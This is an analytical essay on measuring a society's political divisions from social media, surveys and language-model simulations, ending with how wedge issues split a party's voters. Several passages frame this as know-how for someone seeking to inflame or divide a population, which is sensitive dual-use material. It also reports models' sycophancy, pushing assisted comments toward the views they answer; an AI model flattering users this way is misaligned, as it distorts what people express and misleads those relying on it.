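The people who write most of the political text are not typical. In the 2020–21 tweets, users aged 50 and over were 24 per cent of American adults on Twitter but wrote 78 per cent of the political tweets. Törnberg found that the people whose feelings towards the two parties differed most posted about politics most often. In South Korea, Kim and Noh's classifier labelled as hateful 15.2 per cent of comments by the most active 1 per cent of commenters and 5.8 per cent of those by the least active 40 per cent. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) reports that more active users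 were more likely to hold extreme positions.

The group that posts the most can also change quickly. Törnberg estimates that in 2020 Democratic voters' share of posts on Twitter was about 45 points higher than Republican voters' share. By 2024 Republican voters posted slightly more, although Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among the site's users. Anyone who treated posts as a poll would have seen a swing of nearly 50 points, while the margin in the presidential popular vote moved by about six.

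*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) classified 334,002 users of r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, by how often they used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. Neutral users made up 59.4 per cent of the total but wrote only 17.9 per cent of the comments. Some may count as neutral only because they wrote too little to use any of the phrases, so the 59.4 per cent probably overstates how many moderates there are.

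Platforms then decide which posts people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts that the same American users would see in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in 2023. The algorithmic feed contained 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 per cent more from political activists. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in it and liberal posts about 3 per cent more likely. An audit, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), found that the default feed over-represented parties at both extremes, above all the far-right AfD.

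Ranking affects a mapper that samples widely shared posts, but not one that downloads every post. A mapper that collects only from political pages would miss most political content on Facebook. According to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), over 80 per cent of that content came from sources that were not explicitly political.

### Mistaking posts for people

Ordinary readers make much the same error as the map. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked people about an earlier study of Reddit, in which about 3 per cent of active accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. Participants guessed 38 per cent. They were nearly right about the share of Reddit's content that these accounts produced, guessing 38 per cent when the answer was 33, but they attributed it to far too many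 people. The size of the error depends on how toxicity is defined. Under the loosest threshold the researchers tried, 33 per cent of accounts had posted something toxic, and the guesses were only moderately high.

Americans misjudge their political opponents too. A perception gap is the difference between what a group thinks and what its opponents believe it thinks. According to Heterodox Academy's summary of a 2019 study by the non-profit More in Common, Democrats and Republicans typically thought that about twice as many people on the other side held extreme views as actually did. More in Common's *The Perception Gap* adds that the most partisan and politically active people had the widest gaps.

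Later research complicates this. Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity* describes a study in which partisans did not significantly overestimate how extreme the other party's average member was. Their larger mistake was to think that its members all agreed. Victoria Parker writes in *The Atlantic* that, in her own surveys, people judged the other side more accurately on many standard policy issues. The gap is real, but its size seems to depend heavily on the issue and on whether people are asked about the other side's average member or its extremes.

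Language models learn from text that contains both the loud minority's posts and everyone else's beliefs about them, so they might well inherit the error. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten survey questions, then compared the answers with where each party's supporters had placed themselves. They measured exaggeration with a number, γ:

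predicted position = true position + γ × (true position − other party's true position)

A γ of 0 means no exaggeration. Human respondents who answered the same questions averaged 0.44. GPT-4 averaged 0.89, and the models ranged from 0.59 to 1.66. If the invented country's parties are really at 4 and 6, with B at 6, people with a γ of 0.44 would place B at 6.9, GPT-4 would place it at 7.8, and a model with a γ of 1.66 would place it at 9.3.

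The results varied widely between questions, and the models are now old. The benchmark also has a problem, because the models had to place a party, which may be more extreme than its voters. Some of the apparent exaggeration could therefore be accurate. But that applies equally to the human respondents, and the models still exaggerated more.

Newer evidence is mixed. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found that chatbots playing partisans expressed more extreme environmental attitudes than real partisans hold, but the Republican chatbot still reflected Republicans' views far more accurately than Democrats' beliefs about them did. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models also exaggerate how well politics predicts the answers of simulated individuals. However, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*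 (2026) found that models asked directly for a group's spread of opinion made ideological groups look too diverse. Models do inherit distortions, then, but a mapper could not correct for them all with a single adjustment. None of these studies traces the errors to particular training text, and social media posts may not be the main cause.

### Text that isn't anyone's opinion

Some posts don't express the view of the person whose name is on them. Wang and colleagues studied r/politics before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 6.88 million posts and comments from the three months before and after that date and from the same months a year earlier, to separate the effect of the release from seasonal change. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' comments more conservative. Each shift was about 0.003 on a scale from −1 to +1. Because most comments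 score close to zero, that is enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Hostility and toxicity fell slightly.

The ideological shift came mostly from people who had previously commented little. Their comments also became longer and more predictable, as one would expect if they were using a model. Comments that looked machine-assisted tended to move towards the position they were replying to. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. They stress that the text can show a change in what people posted but not in what they believed. A map made from these comments would still show a public moving apart on the issues and becoming more polite.

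The study doesn't show how much of the forum was machine-written, because Wang and colleagues labelled the 30 per cent of comments with the lowest "human" scores as assisted, which fixed the share in advance. The average comment received a human probability of only 28.6 per cent, even though nine of the twelve months in the sample predated ChatGPT. The detector may still be useful for comparing groups of comments, but someone mapping political divisions couldn't rely on it to remove the machine-written ones. The slant measure is also open to doubt, since longer and more formal comments may just contain more phrases from congressional speeches.

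Coordinated campaigns contaminate the sample more directly. If an operator in the invented country ran 60 fake accounts that copied A's fervent supporters, A's fervent wing would look twice as large as it is. Kim and Noh checked for such campaigns by measuring how similar each account's comments were to one another, and concluded that the few accounts with heavy duplication were unlikely to affect their results. That check would probably miss a model that worded every comment differently. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) labelled 42 per cent of the political posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as propaganda. Political posts were only 2.5 per cent of the total, but a program that gathered text from the whole web could count them as public opinion.

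### Silence, censorship and thin coverage

People also keep opinions to themselves. The "spiral of silence" is the theory that people who think they are in a minority speak less, which makes their view look even rarer. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, asked members of political Reddit forums how likely they would be to post their view on topics such as abortion and military spending. Participants were likely to post in 47.2 per cent of cases when they thought most members agreed with them, and in 27.9 per cent otherwise. At these rates, if a forum's members split 60 to 40 and everyone knows it, the posts would split about 72 to 28.

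The sample was small, with 439 answers from 58 people, and the situations were hypothetical. But Zhao and colleagues found a similar distortion in actual content on r/politics, where 58.6 per cent of active members called themselves liberal and 74.4 per cent of the shared links went to liberal sources. Silence may not be the only reason for that difference, since liberals might also post more.

Censorship is harder to measure and probably does more damage. It removes the opinions that a government finds most threatening, and fear stops people from writing them. A map of a censored country could therefore show agreement on the question that most divides it. Open forums also lose a lot of text. Moderators removed between 16 and 41.5 per cent of submissions in the twelve forums that Zhao and colleagues studied, though presumably much of this was spam or off topic.

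When a language has little public text, there is less for a model to learn from and for a mapper to read. Korean has plenty, yet Kim and Noh still got their best results from models trained specifically on Korean online comments. They warn that users invent spellings and coded expressions that hide hostility from classifiers. A language with few speakers online may have no specialised model and too little text to train one. Countries where such languages are spoken often have few good surveys too, so a mapper might not find out that the map was wrong. The studies in this section come mainly from the United States, with a few from Europe and South Korea, and their figures may not carry over to a country where most political talk happens in person or in private chat groups.

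### Weighting the sample

Pollsters have long worked with unrepresentative samples, and a mapper could borrow their main remedy, post-stratification. It has three steps:

1. Divide the population into groups whose sizes are known from a census or a good survey, such as age groups.
2. Estimate opinion separately within each group.
3. Average the estimates, weighting each group by its share of the population.

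Suppose 70 per cent of political tweets by Twitter users aged 50 and over support a new tax, against 40 per cent of those by younger users. The older group writes 78 per cent of political tweets, so the raw average is 0.78 × 70 + 0.22 × 40, or about 63 per cent. Weighting by share of users, of which the older group makes up 24 per cent, gives 0.24 × 70 + 0.76 × 40, or about 47 per cent, which is no longer a majority. To represent the whole country, the mapper would weight by census shares instead.

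Weighting works only if the people who post resemble the people in the same group who don't. In the invented country, weighting by party would restore the correct balance between A, B and neither, but the gap between A and B would still be 6.75, because A's fervent supporters would still be counted in place of its moderates. Weighting by age, sex and region would normally help even less. Weighting also can't recover an opinion that nobody in a group dares to express, and it requires facts about authors that many accounts don't reveal.

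A survey that asked people what they thought and how often they posted would allow better weights. But it would already measure their opinions, so the posts would add information only between surveys or on questions the survey left out. Even then, the relationship between posters and the public would have to stay stable, which it clearly did not on Twitter between 2020 and 2024. Researchers could also encourage quiet people to talk. TU Dresden's *New Paper* (2025) describes an experiment in which 520 people discussed 20 political issues on Reddit, and paying them made participation more equal. This is close to running a survey, and it loses much of the advantage of using existing text.

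### Whether the loud minority is enough

Someone who wants to inflame a society may not care what the median citizen thinks. The most active users are easy to find, write most of the political content and are more hostile than average. If they are the intended audience, a sample of their posts has little bias. They can also influence people who never post. In Lee, Neumann and colleagues' experiment, telling people how few accounts post toxic comments made them feel better and see less moral decline in the country, although it did not change their general trust in others. This suggests mistaking the loud minority for the public itself does some harm.

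Zhao and colleagues recall that when a racist photo of Virginia's governor surfaced in 2019, social media condemned him almost universally and leading politicians told him to resign. But a poll found that most Virginians, and especially Black Virginians, were more inclined to keep him in office. A map of the online reaction would have been good enough for someone who wanted to put pressure on politicians, but it would have misled anyone who used it to predict how voters would react.

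## Recovering the structure of disagreement

Suppose a mapper in the invented country has read everyone's positions correctly, including those of the quiet people. The result is a table with a row for each of the 1,000 voters and a column for each issue. With 50 issues, the table has 50,000 entries, too many for anyone to see a fault line by looking at them. To turn the table into a map, the mapper has to work out how the positions are related.

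### Ideal points

For votes in parliaments, political scientists usually do this with an ideal-point model. It gives each person i a position on a line, θᵢ, and gives each proposal j two numbers of its own. In one common version, the probability that the person supports the proposal is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aⱼ + bⱼθᵢ))

Here aⱼ is how popular the proposal is with someone at zero, and bⱼ is how strongly support for it depends on a person's position. The idea is much the same as in Wordfish, with votes in place of words. Three proposals in the invented country might look like this:

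| Proposal | a | b | Chance of a yes at −1 | Chance of a yes at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidies | 0 | 2 | 12% | 88% |
| New airport | 0 | 0.2 | 45% | 55% |
| Flood relief | 3 | 0.2 | 94% | 96% |

If half the voters are at −1 and half at +1, farm subsidies and the airport each have the support of half the country. Opinion polls would make the two issues look equally divisive, but only farm subsidies divide voters along the main line of disagreement.

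A researcher sees only the votes and has to infer people's positions from them. Someone who supports farm subsidies has a 0.88 probability of being at +1, which rises to 0.98 if they also support a second proposal with the same a and b. Support for the airport raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.55. In practice the researcher doesn't know a and b either, so a computer estimates them together with the positions, as in Wordfish.

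Andreou and Sirivianos note in *Two Fault Lines* (2026) that a single left–right dimension accounts for most of the variation in legislators' votes, although a second dimension helps in some legislatures and periods. They also cite a warning from Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks that when parties are strongly polarised, votes follow the party split, so a single dimension fits well even if legislators disagree about several unrelated things. That dimension may then reflect party discipline more than conviction, and disputes within a party don't show up in it.

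### Belief networks

Another approach keeps the issues separate and records the links between them. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 varied statements. Agreement that the government should prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with agreement that more guns are bad for society, although neither view follows from the other. A belief network draws each issue as a point and joins two points if answers to one help predict answers to the other, usually after controlling for the respondents' other answers.

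According to *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025), a shift in one belief can trigger changes in others, while a belief tied to many other commitments may resist outside influence. If that is right, a map of these links would be useful to anyone trying to change minds. But a single survey shows only which beliefs occur together, not whether someone who changed their mind about guns would then change it about the climate.

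The same correlations can also be used to count a country's separate divisions. *SimPol* (2026), which models belief networks in European countries, uses a measure called effective rank. For two yes-or-no divisions with correlation r, the variation splits into two independent directions, with shares of (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2. The effective rank is e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p and each p is one of the shares. In the cross-cutting version of the invented country, r is 0, so the shares are equal and the effective rank is 2. In the reinforcing version, r is 0.8, so the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the effective rank is about 1.4. Earlier research cited in *SimPol* found that measures of this kind tend to fall as ideological polarization grows.

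### Embeddings

Ideal points and belief networks are usually built from a fixed list of questions, so they miss any dispute that nobody thought to ask about. In *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, Waller and Anderson (2020) instead used 5.1 billion Reddit comments from 2005 to 2018. They ignored the text and recorded only who had commented in which of 10,006 communities. From these records they computed an embedding, which gave each community 150 coordinates and placed communities with unexpectedly similar sets of commenters close together.

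To find a political direction, Waller and Anderson took two communities that differ mainly in party, r/democrats and r/Conservative, and calculated the difference between their coordinates. They added nine other pairs of similar communities whose differences pointed in nearly the same direction, such as the forums for questioning supporters of Hillary Clinton and of Donald Trump, and averaged the ten. A community's partisan score is its position along that average direction. The method can place groups that rarely talk about politics. For example, a forum for lesbian gamers scored well to the left, although its membership overlapped little with that of political communities.

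The scores closely matched the declared leanings of communities that have one, with a correlation of 0.92. For forums about particular cities, the correlation with the city's vote in 2016 was only 0.39. Reddit's users are not representative of voters. Communities with younger members leaned right on Reddit, for example, whereas Americans under 30 voted for Clinton by 58 per cent to 28. The method also requires the researcher to specify the division. Someone who already knows that a country has two camps, and can name a community from each, can find where the others fall, but a division without known examples could go unnoticed among the 150 coordinates.

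Mapping the same communities month by month, rather than in a single snapshot, revealed that Reddit became much more polarised around the 2016 election even though few individual users moved towards the extremes. The change came disproportionately from people who were new to the site or to its political forums.

Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) mapped beliefs instead of communities in *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*. They turned 197,306 votes by 40,280 Debate.org users into sentences, each stating that the user agreed or disagreed with a motion. They then trained a small language model to place two sentences closer together if the same people tended to hold both views. Before this training, the model arranged the sentences by meaning, and Democrats and Republicans overlapped on its map. After training on the votes, the two groups formed separate clusters.

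The map captured the broad layout of disagreement fairly well. Across 48 contested issues, the distance between an issue's supporters and opponents correlated at 0.63 with how far the issue split the parties. Smoking bans and affirmative action did not line up with the party axis, so the map could also show some divisions that cross party lines. But when Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues used a person's position to predict that person's vote in a new debate, they were right only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common side. Predictions were better for people with long voting records, but most users had short ones.

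### Community Notes

One system that infers a political axis is already in daily use. On X, volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. If X simply published the notes with the best ratings, the larger camp would usually win. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who developed the system at what was then Twitter, therefore predict the rating that user u will give to note n as

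r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient this user is. The product fᵤfₙ is the political part. It is positive when user and note are on the same side of the axis and negative when they are on opposite sides. What remains, iₙ, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. X knows none of these values in advance, and nobody labels the users as left or right. A computer chooses the values that minimise

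Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15(iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03(fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The second and third parts penalize large values. Because the penalty on the i's is five times as heavy as the one on the f's, the computer attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can, and attributes only the remainder to the note itself. A note counts as helpful if its iₙ is at least 0.40. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the same weights and threshold for the core of the system, and X has since added other checks.

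Suppose that μ is 0.4, every user has an iᵤ of 0, and nine-tenths of the raters happen to be at +1 and the rest at −1. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

| Note about | iₙ | fₙ | Rating at +1 | Rating at −1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scam | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 |
| Immigration | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

The averages are almost the same, but only the scam note passes the threshold. Real notes show a similar pattern. In Andreou and Sirivianos' data, X had published 27 per cent of notes about scams and 7 per cent of notes about immigration.

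The same calculation can find the notes that people in both camps accept, which have the highest iₙ, or those that divide the camps most sharply, which have the largest fₙ in either direction. X uses it to find agreement, with some success. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues compared the notes it selected with those selected by a simpler rule, which required 84 per cent of ratings to be favourable. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points. Polis, a tool for public consultations, similarly groups participants by their votes on one another's statements and promotes the statements that all the groups support.

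Andreou and Sirivianos report that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the axis to align with independent measures of left-right ideology in 13 countries. But Andreou and Sirivianos also found that one axis is too few. They refitted the model to as many as 212.9 million public ratings and tested how well it predicted ratings they had held back. On the scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no axis, 0.309 with one and 0.290 with two, while a third made almost no difference. Wojcik and colleagues had gained little from a second axis in 2022, but they had only a few thousand raters.

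Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine lie furthest out on the second axis, which Andreou and Sirivianos interpret as trust in institutions. To check that the axis didn't just reflect topics, they estimated raters' positions using only notes on other subjects, and those positions still predicted how people rated notes on COVID-19 and Ukraine. The second dimension in that test matched the supposed trust axis only weakly, so their interpretation is less certain than the axis's existence. Whatever it measures, the axis affects which notes people see. Among heavily rated notes that barely split left from right, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little division on the second axis, and 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most. With only one axis, the model records the divisive notes as mildly unpopular, so anyone using it to look for divisions that cut across left and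 right could miss them.

Ratings also can't locate the political centre. Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, give an example with three raters, at −0.5, 0 and 2. A left-leaning note has a true quality of 0.8 and a right-leaning note has a true quality of 0.6. If all the raters are moved one unit to the left and the qualities are changed to −0.2 and 1.6 respectively, every predicted rating stays the same, but the worse note now ranks first. No amount of rating data can show which version is right. In practice, the penalties determine which version the model picks, by placing the neutral point somewhere between true neutrality and the average rater. Under the study's assumptions, the ranking is therefore right only if the raters are neutral on average. Such a map can show who is close to whom, but its "moderates" are only in the middle of whoever took part,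 and the last section gave reasons to doubt that the participants are typical.

### Clustering survey answers

A good survey solves that problem because its respondents represent the population. Young and colleagues, who found that American opinion has divided since 2008, used election surveys to map it. For each survey, they took answers to 14 questions on subjects such as abortion, health insurance and racial inequality, and used an algorithm called k-means to sort the respondents into two clusters. The algorithm chooses two centres, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

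Young and colleagues measured how far apart the clusters were (separation), how much people within each cluster disagreed (dispersion), and how equal the clusters were in size. They regard a society as most polarised when its clusters are far apart, internally united and equally large. These measures don't use party labels. If the study had compared Democrats with Republicans, the gap could have widened without anyone changing their mind, because people had moved to the party that suited them.

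On a scale from 0 to 1, separation in the United States rose from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, despite a slight fall after 2020. The clusters' dispersion and relative size hardly changed, but they moved apart on all 14 questions, and abortion was among those with the biggest changes. Divisions on different issues now align more closely. In 1988, people with generally right-wing opinions were not much more likely than others to want strict abortion laws, but now they are.

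Young and colleagues applied the same method to 247 surveys conducted in 105 countries between 1999 and 2022 and found no matching trend worldwide. In the 76 countries with more than one survey, separation between clusters grew by 0.0008 a year, about a fifth of the average American rate, though the comparison is rough because the questions differed. People within each cluster also came to disagree slightly more, which counts against polarization under the study's definition. Cultural questions, such as whether homosexuality or abortion can be justified, divided the clusters most. Less developed countries usually had a large conservative cluster and a small liberal one, while the two were closer in size in richer countries.

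The method's weak point is that k-means always returns two clusters, even when the population has no camps. If answers to a single question formed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, splitting it in the middle would give a separation of 0.32. A score for one year is therefore poor evidence that a country has split in two. The change from year to year is more informative. In the American data, the distance between self-described liberals and conservatives rose over the same period.

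### Whether models already hold the map

If a language model had learned the structure of opinion from its training text, someone mapping a society's divisions could question the model instead of running a survey. Early results suggested that this might work. *Geospatial AI, Dataverse Metadata, and the Study of Place-Based Government* (EBanks and Jain, 2026) describes CommunityLM, a 2022 project by Jiang and colleagues. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets by Democrats and another on as many by Republicans, had each copy complete phrases about 16 public figures and 14 social groups, and scored how favourable the results were. Comparing the two copies' scores correctly predicted which party's supporters liked a person or group more in about 97 per cent of cases. But this is an easy question, and a method based on keyword search did nearly as well, with an F1 score of 0.93 against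 0.97.

Researchers then began to use models as simulated respondents. They tell a model that it is, for example, a 45-year-old white man and a strong Republican, and ask it survey questions. Argyle and colleagues (2023) found that the answers reproduced patterns of opinion in American surveys. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues released OpinionQA, which contains 1,506 survey questions and the answers of 80,098 Americans. It became a leading benchmark for comparing models' opinions with those of real groups. Bisbee and colleagues (2024), however, found that simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt and the date the researchers ran it.

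These results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish three things a map needs: the average opinion of each group, the spread of opinion within it, and the correlations between issues.

Models are best at predicting average answers, particularly their order. In the preregistered study *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), the ranking of 22 questions by simulated respondents' average answers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the ranking from real respondents. The simulated respondents also correctly predicted differences between groups on three of the four characteristics tested. Comparisons between countries are harder. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite a test on the European Social Survey in which simulated country averages were unrelated to real ones until the prompt named the country. The correlation for the typical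 question was then 0.52.

The size of the gap between groups is less reliable, and spread and correlation are worse. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. On one of these surveys, with questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, the simulated public compared with the real one as follows (1 means a perfect match):

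| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Variation that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

The simulated partisans are stereotypes who hold the party line on everything, whereas most real people form their opinions issue by issue. The strongest model did worst, but it ran with little reasoning and gave all of a simulated person's answers at once, which may encourage consistency.

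If the invented country splits evenly on each of two issues, and views on them correlate at 0.2, then 40 per cent of people combine a position typical of one camp with a position typical of the other. If a model multiplies that correlation by 2.8, as Gemma did on average, the share falls to 22 per cent. If it multiplies it by 4.65, the share falls below 4 per cent. The model's map then omits almost all the people who hold a cross-cutting society together, and makes a country with weakly related divisions look close to splitting in two.

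The same problem appears in Europe. Suchecki and Florès used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to simulate 14,000 real people in 28 European countries, then compared the simulated and real answers to 15 questions. The profile in the prompt accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the simulated answers as in the real ones. Real answers varied along nearly ten effective directions, compared with about five for simulated answers, though the study counts directions slightly differently from *SimPol*. Simulated answers also depended more on a person's stated values and less on their country than real answers did, so the models may miss some of what makes each country's politics distinctive.

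A simulated person's answers correlated at only 0.28 (Gemini) and 0.26 (GPT-5-mini) with those of the person it imitated. Even a perfect guess from the same profile would reach only about 0.44, because people with identical profiles disagree and the prompt contains nothing that could tell them apart. Running the same prompt repeatedly added only 12 per cent of the missing variation.

A mapper could instead ask a model directly how issues relate. Ma and Powell had GPT-4o predict a person's answer to one of their 64 statements from that person's answer to another, for every pair of statements and every possible answer. The resulting correlations tracked the human ones well, at 0.77, and nearly as well for pairs with little similarity in wording. GPT-4o had evidently learned associations that do not follow from the meaning of the words.

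The estimated correlations clustered near −1 and 1, while the human ones ran from −0.65 to 0.76. Some of this exaggeration probably comes from the method. Suppose the model's best guesses are 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 as the given answer rises from 1 to 5. The guesses barely change, yet they correlate with the given answers at 0.89, because a best guess leaves out all the disagreement among real people. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o can identify which issues go together, but poor evidence of how strongly it links them. Order was easier to recover than distance, as it was in Attia and Chudziak's test of party priorities.

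Bang and colleagues tried to improve simulated respondents with the usual remedies, including asking for diverse opinions, adding a life story, and making the model's choices more random. With Qwen, these brought the correlations closer to the human level, but mostly by making each simulated person erratic. When real respondents answered the same questions ten days apart, 8 per cent of their answers switched sides, compared with 15 to 18 per cent for the simulated respondents.

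Their own method gives each simulated person lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and particular issues on which the person departs from the party line, with more departures for people who follow politics less. Among methods compared at a similar level of consistency, this one came closest to the human correlations with each of two models on each of three surveys. With Qwen on the survey in the table, it closed about half of the gap between the best alternative and the match that a second sample of real people would achieve. Even these simulated people overreacted to messages. News-style framing moved real people's opinions by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for the plain simulated public and 0.39 to 0.48 for the improved one. The models were nevertheless good at predicting which framing would affect which issue.

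The improved method also needs the published results of a real survey, broken down by party, to set the averages. A mapper with access to the individual answers could more simply fit a standard statistical model to them. Suchecki and Florès cite a comparison by Kumagae and Kaneko on two American surveys, in which such a model reproduced the range of real people's answers better than any of six language models. Simulated respondents would be most useful in countries without such surveys, but there a mapper would have no way to correct the stereotypes.

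## Issue ownership and the search for wedge issues

Someone with a perfect map of the invented country would still have to work out which divisions were useful. A bitter dispute can change nothing because everyone already votes according to it, while one that might break up a party may not matter to many people yet. Political scientists have two main accounts of how parties choose what to fight about. In one, parties talk about the issues on which voters trust them. In the other, they look for issues that split their opponents.

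### Issue ownership

A party owns an issue if voters believe it would handle that issue better than its rivals would. Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie argued in 1983 that parties compete mostly by drawing attention to the issues that favour them, and less by changing their positions. Petrocik (1996) developed a related theory for American elections in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case Study*. He argued that campaigns set the criteria by which voters choose, so candidates should emphasise issues on which voters rate them above their opponents.

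Suppose that 100 undecided voters in the invented country trust party A more on hospitals and party B more on defence. If 40 of them vote on hospitals and 60 on defence, B wins the group by 60 to 40. If a scandal about waiting lists reverses those proportions, A wins by 60 to 40. The scandal has made hospitals more salient without changing anyone's opinion of either party.

In American presidential campaigns, winners have tended to stress their own party's issues more than losers have. That fits the theory, but candidates who are behind may need to change the subject, so losing could be the reason they stress their own issues less. "Ownership" can also mean two things, since voters may see a green party as the party of the environment without trusting it to run environmental policy. Van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt (2014), in *Exploiting the cracks*, point out that such theories treat the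 importance a party gives to an issue as more or less stable, whereas later research found that it varies. Their own results suggest that some parties push an issue because it hurts other parties, whether or not they own it.

### Dividing the majority

The political scientist William Riker used the word "heresthetics" for the art of winning by changing what a choice is about, without changing people's preferences. In 1986 he wrote that the opposition's basic device is to "divide the majority with some new alternative". This can work because parties are alliances of people who agree on one major issue but disagree on many smaller ones.

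A small example shows why a new issue is dangerous. Suppose tax is the only issue and voters form three equal groups, which want taxes at 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale. A party at 5 can't lose to any rival, because a rival on either side of it wins only the group at that end.

On a second issue, how much river water farmers may use, the groups stand at 2, 8 and 2. Each voter supports whichever party is closer overall. If the party stands at 5 on tax and 2 on water, it is 3, 6 and 3 away from the groups. A rival at 4 on both issues is 2.8, 4.1 and 4.5 away, so it takes the first two groups and wins. A different position on water wouldn't have made the party safe, because with two or more issues some alternative can nearly always beat it. The rival is vulnerable too, because the two groups in its new majority disagree about both tax and water.

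*De mobilisatie van wigissues in meerpartijenstelsels* (Van de Wardt, de Vries and Hobolt, 2015) gives the example of Abraham Lincoln, who divided the Democratic Party in the 1860 presidential election by politicising slavery. Southern Democrats wanted slavery to spread further across the country, and the party's northern wing disagreed. The strategy can also hurt the party that uses it. Barry Goldwater, who could already expect to lose, used race as a wedge issue in his 1960s presidential campaign, and Edward Carmines and James Stimson judged that he probably did his party more harm than good.

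### Three disputes in the invented country

How would someone recognise a wedge issue in a table of opinions? Take the invented country's 300 supporters of A and 300 supporters of B, and three proposals: a tax rise, a plan to give farmers more water rights, and a reform of the calendar. On a yes-or-no question, the variance of opinion is p(1 − p), where p is the share in favour. It is largest, at 0.25, when people split evenly. If p_A and p_B are the shares in favour within each party, and the parties are the same size, the variance is the sum of two parts:

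between parties = [(p_A − p_B) / 2]²

within parties = [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / 2

| | A in favour | B in favour | Between parties | Within parties | Within A alone | Within B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rise | 90% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Water rights | 55% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.1475 | 0.2475 | 0.0475 |
| Calendar reform | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Water rights is the wedge issue, because A is almost evenly split on it and B is nearly unanimous. This shows only when A and B have separate columns. Water rights comes second both in polarisation by party, where tax is first, and in disagreement within parties, where calendar reform is first. Most ways of mapping disagreement would find tax first. An ideal-point model, for instance, would give it the highest b.

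Suppose B campaigns for the water plan, A's leaders oppose it, and one in five people who disagree with their own party care enough to switch. A loses 33 of its 165 supporters who want the plan and gains 3 of the 15 B supporters who oppose it, so a tie at 300 each becomes 330 to 270 in B's favour. The same rate of switching on tax or calendar reform would leave the parties tied, because equal numbers would leave each party.

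A's leaders could instead back the plan. 135 of their supporters would disagree with them, but B also backs the plan, so it has nothing to offer those supporters. They might not vote, or they might join a new party that opposed the plan.

All this depends on salience, because voters who don't care much about the water plan won't switch parties over it. Calendar reform could in principle split both parties, but for now it harms neither. Soft drugs and same-sex marriage are real disputes of this kind. In Western Europe, they have divided the public as a whole much more than they have divided one party's voters from another's.

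The right issue also depends on the goal. Water rights would suit someone who wants B to beat A, but the tax might work better for someone who only wants people to be angrier with one another. That was apparently the aim of the Russian operators who promoted divisive issues to Americans.

### Voters who disagree with their own party

In the example, one in five dissenters switched, but the real figure is hard to establish. *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), by Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields, sets out the best-known theory. It is about "cross-pressured" voters, who support a party but disagree with it on something they care about. A campaign tries to raise that issue with them and make them believe their own candidate will ignore it or make things worse. It can target these messages narrowly so that its other supporters, who may disagree, don't hear them.

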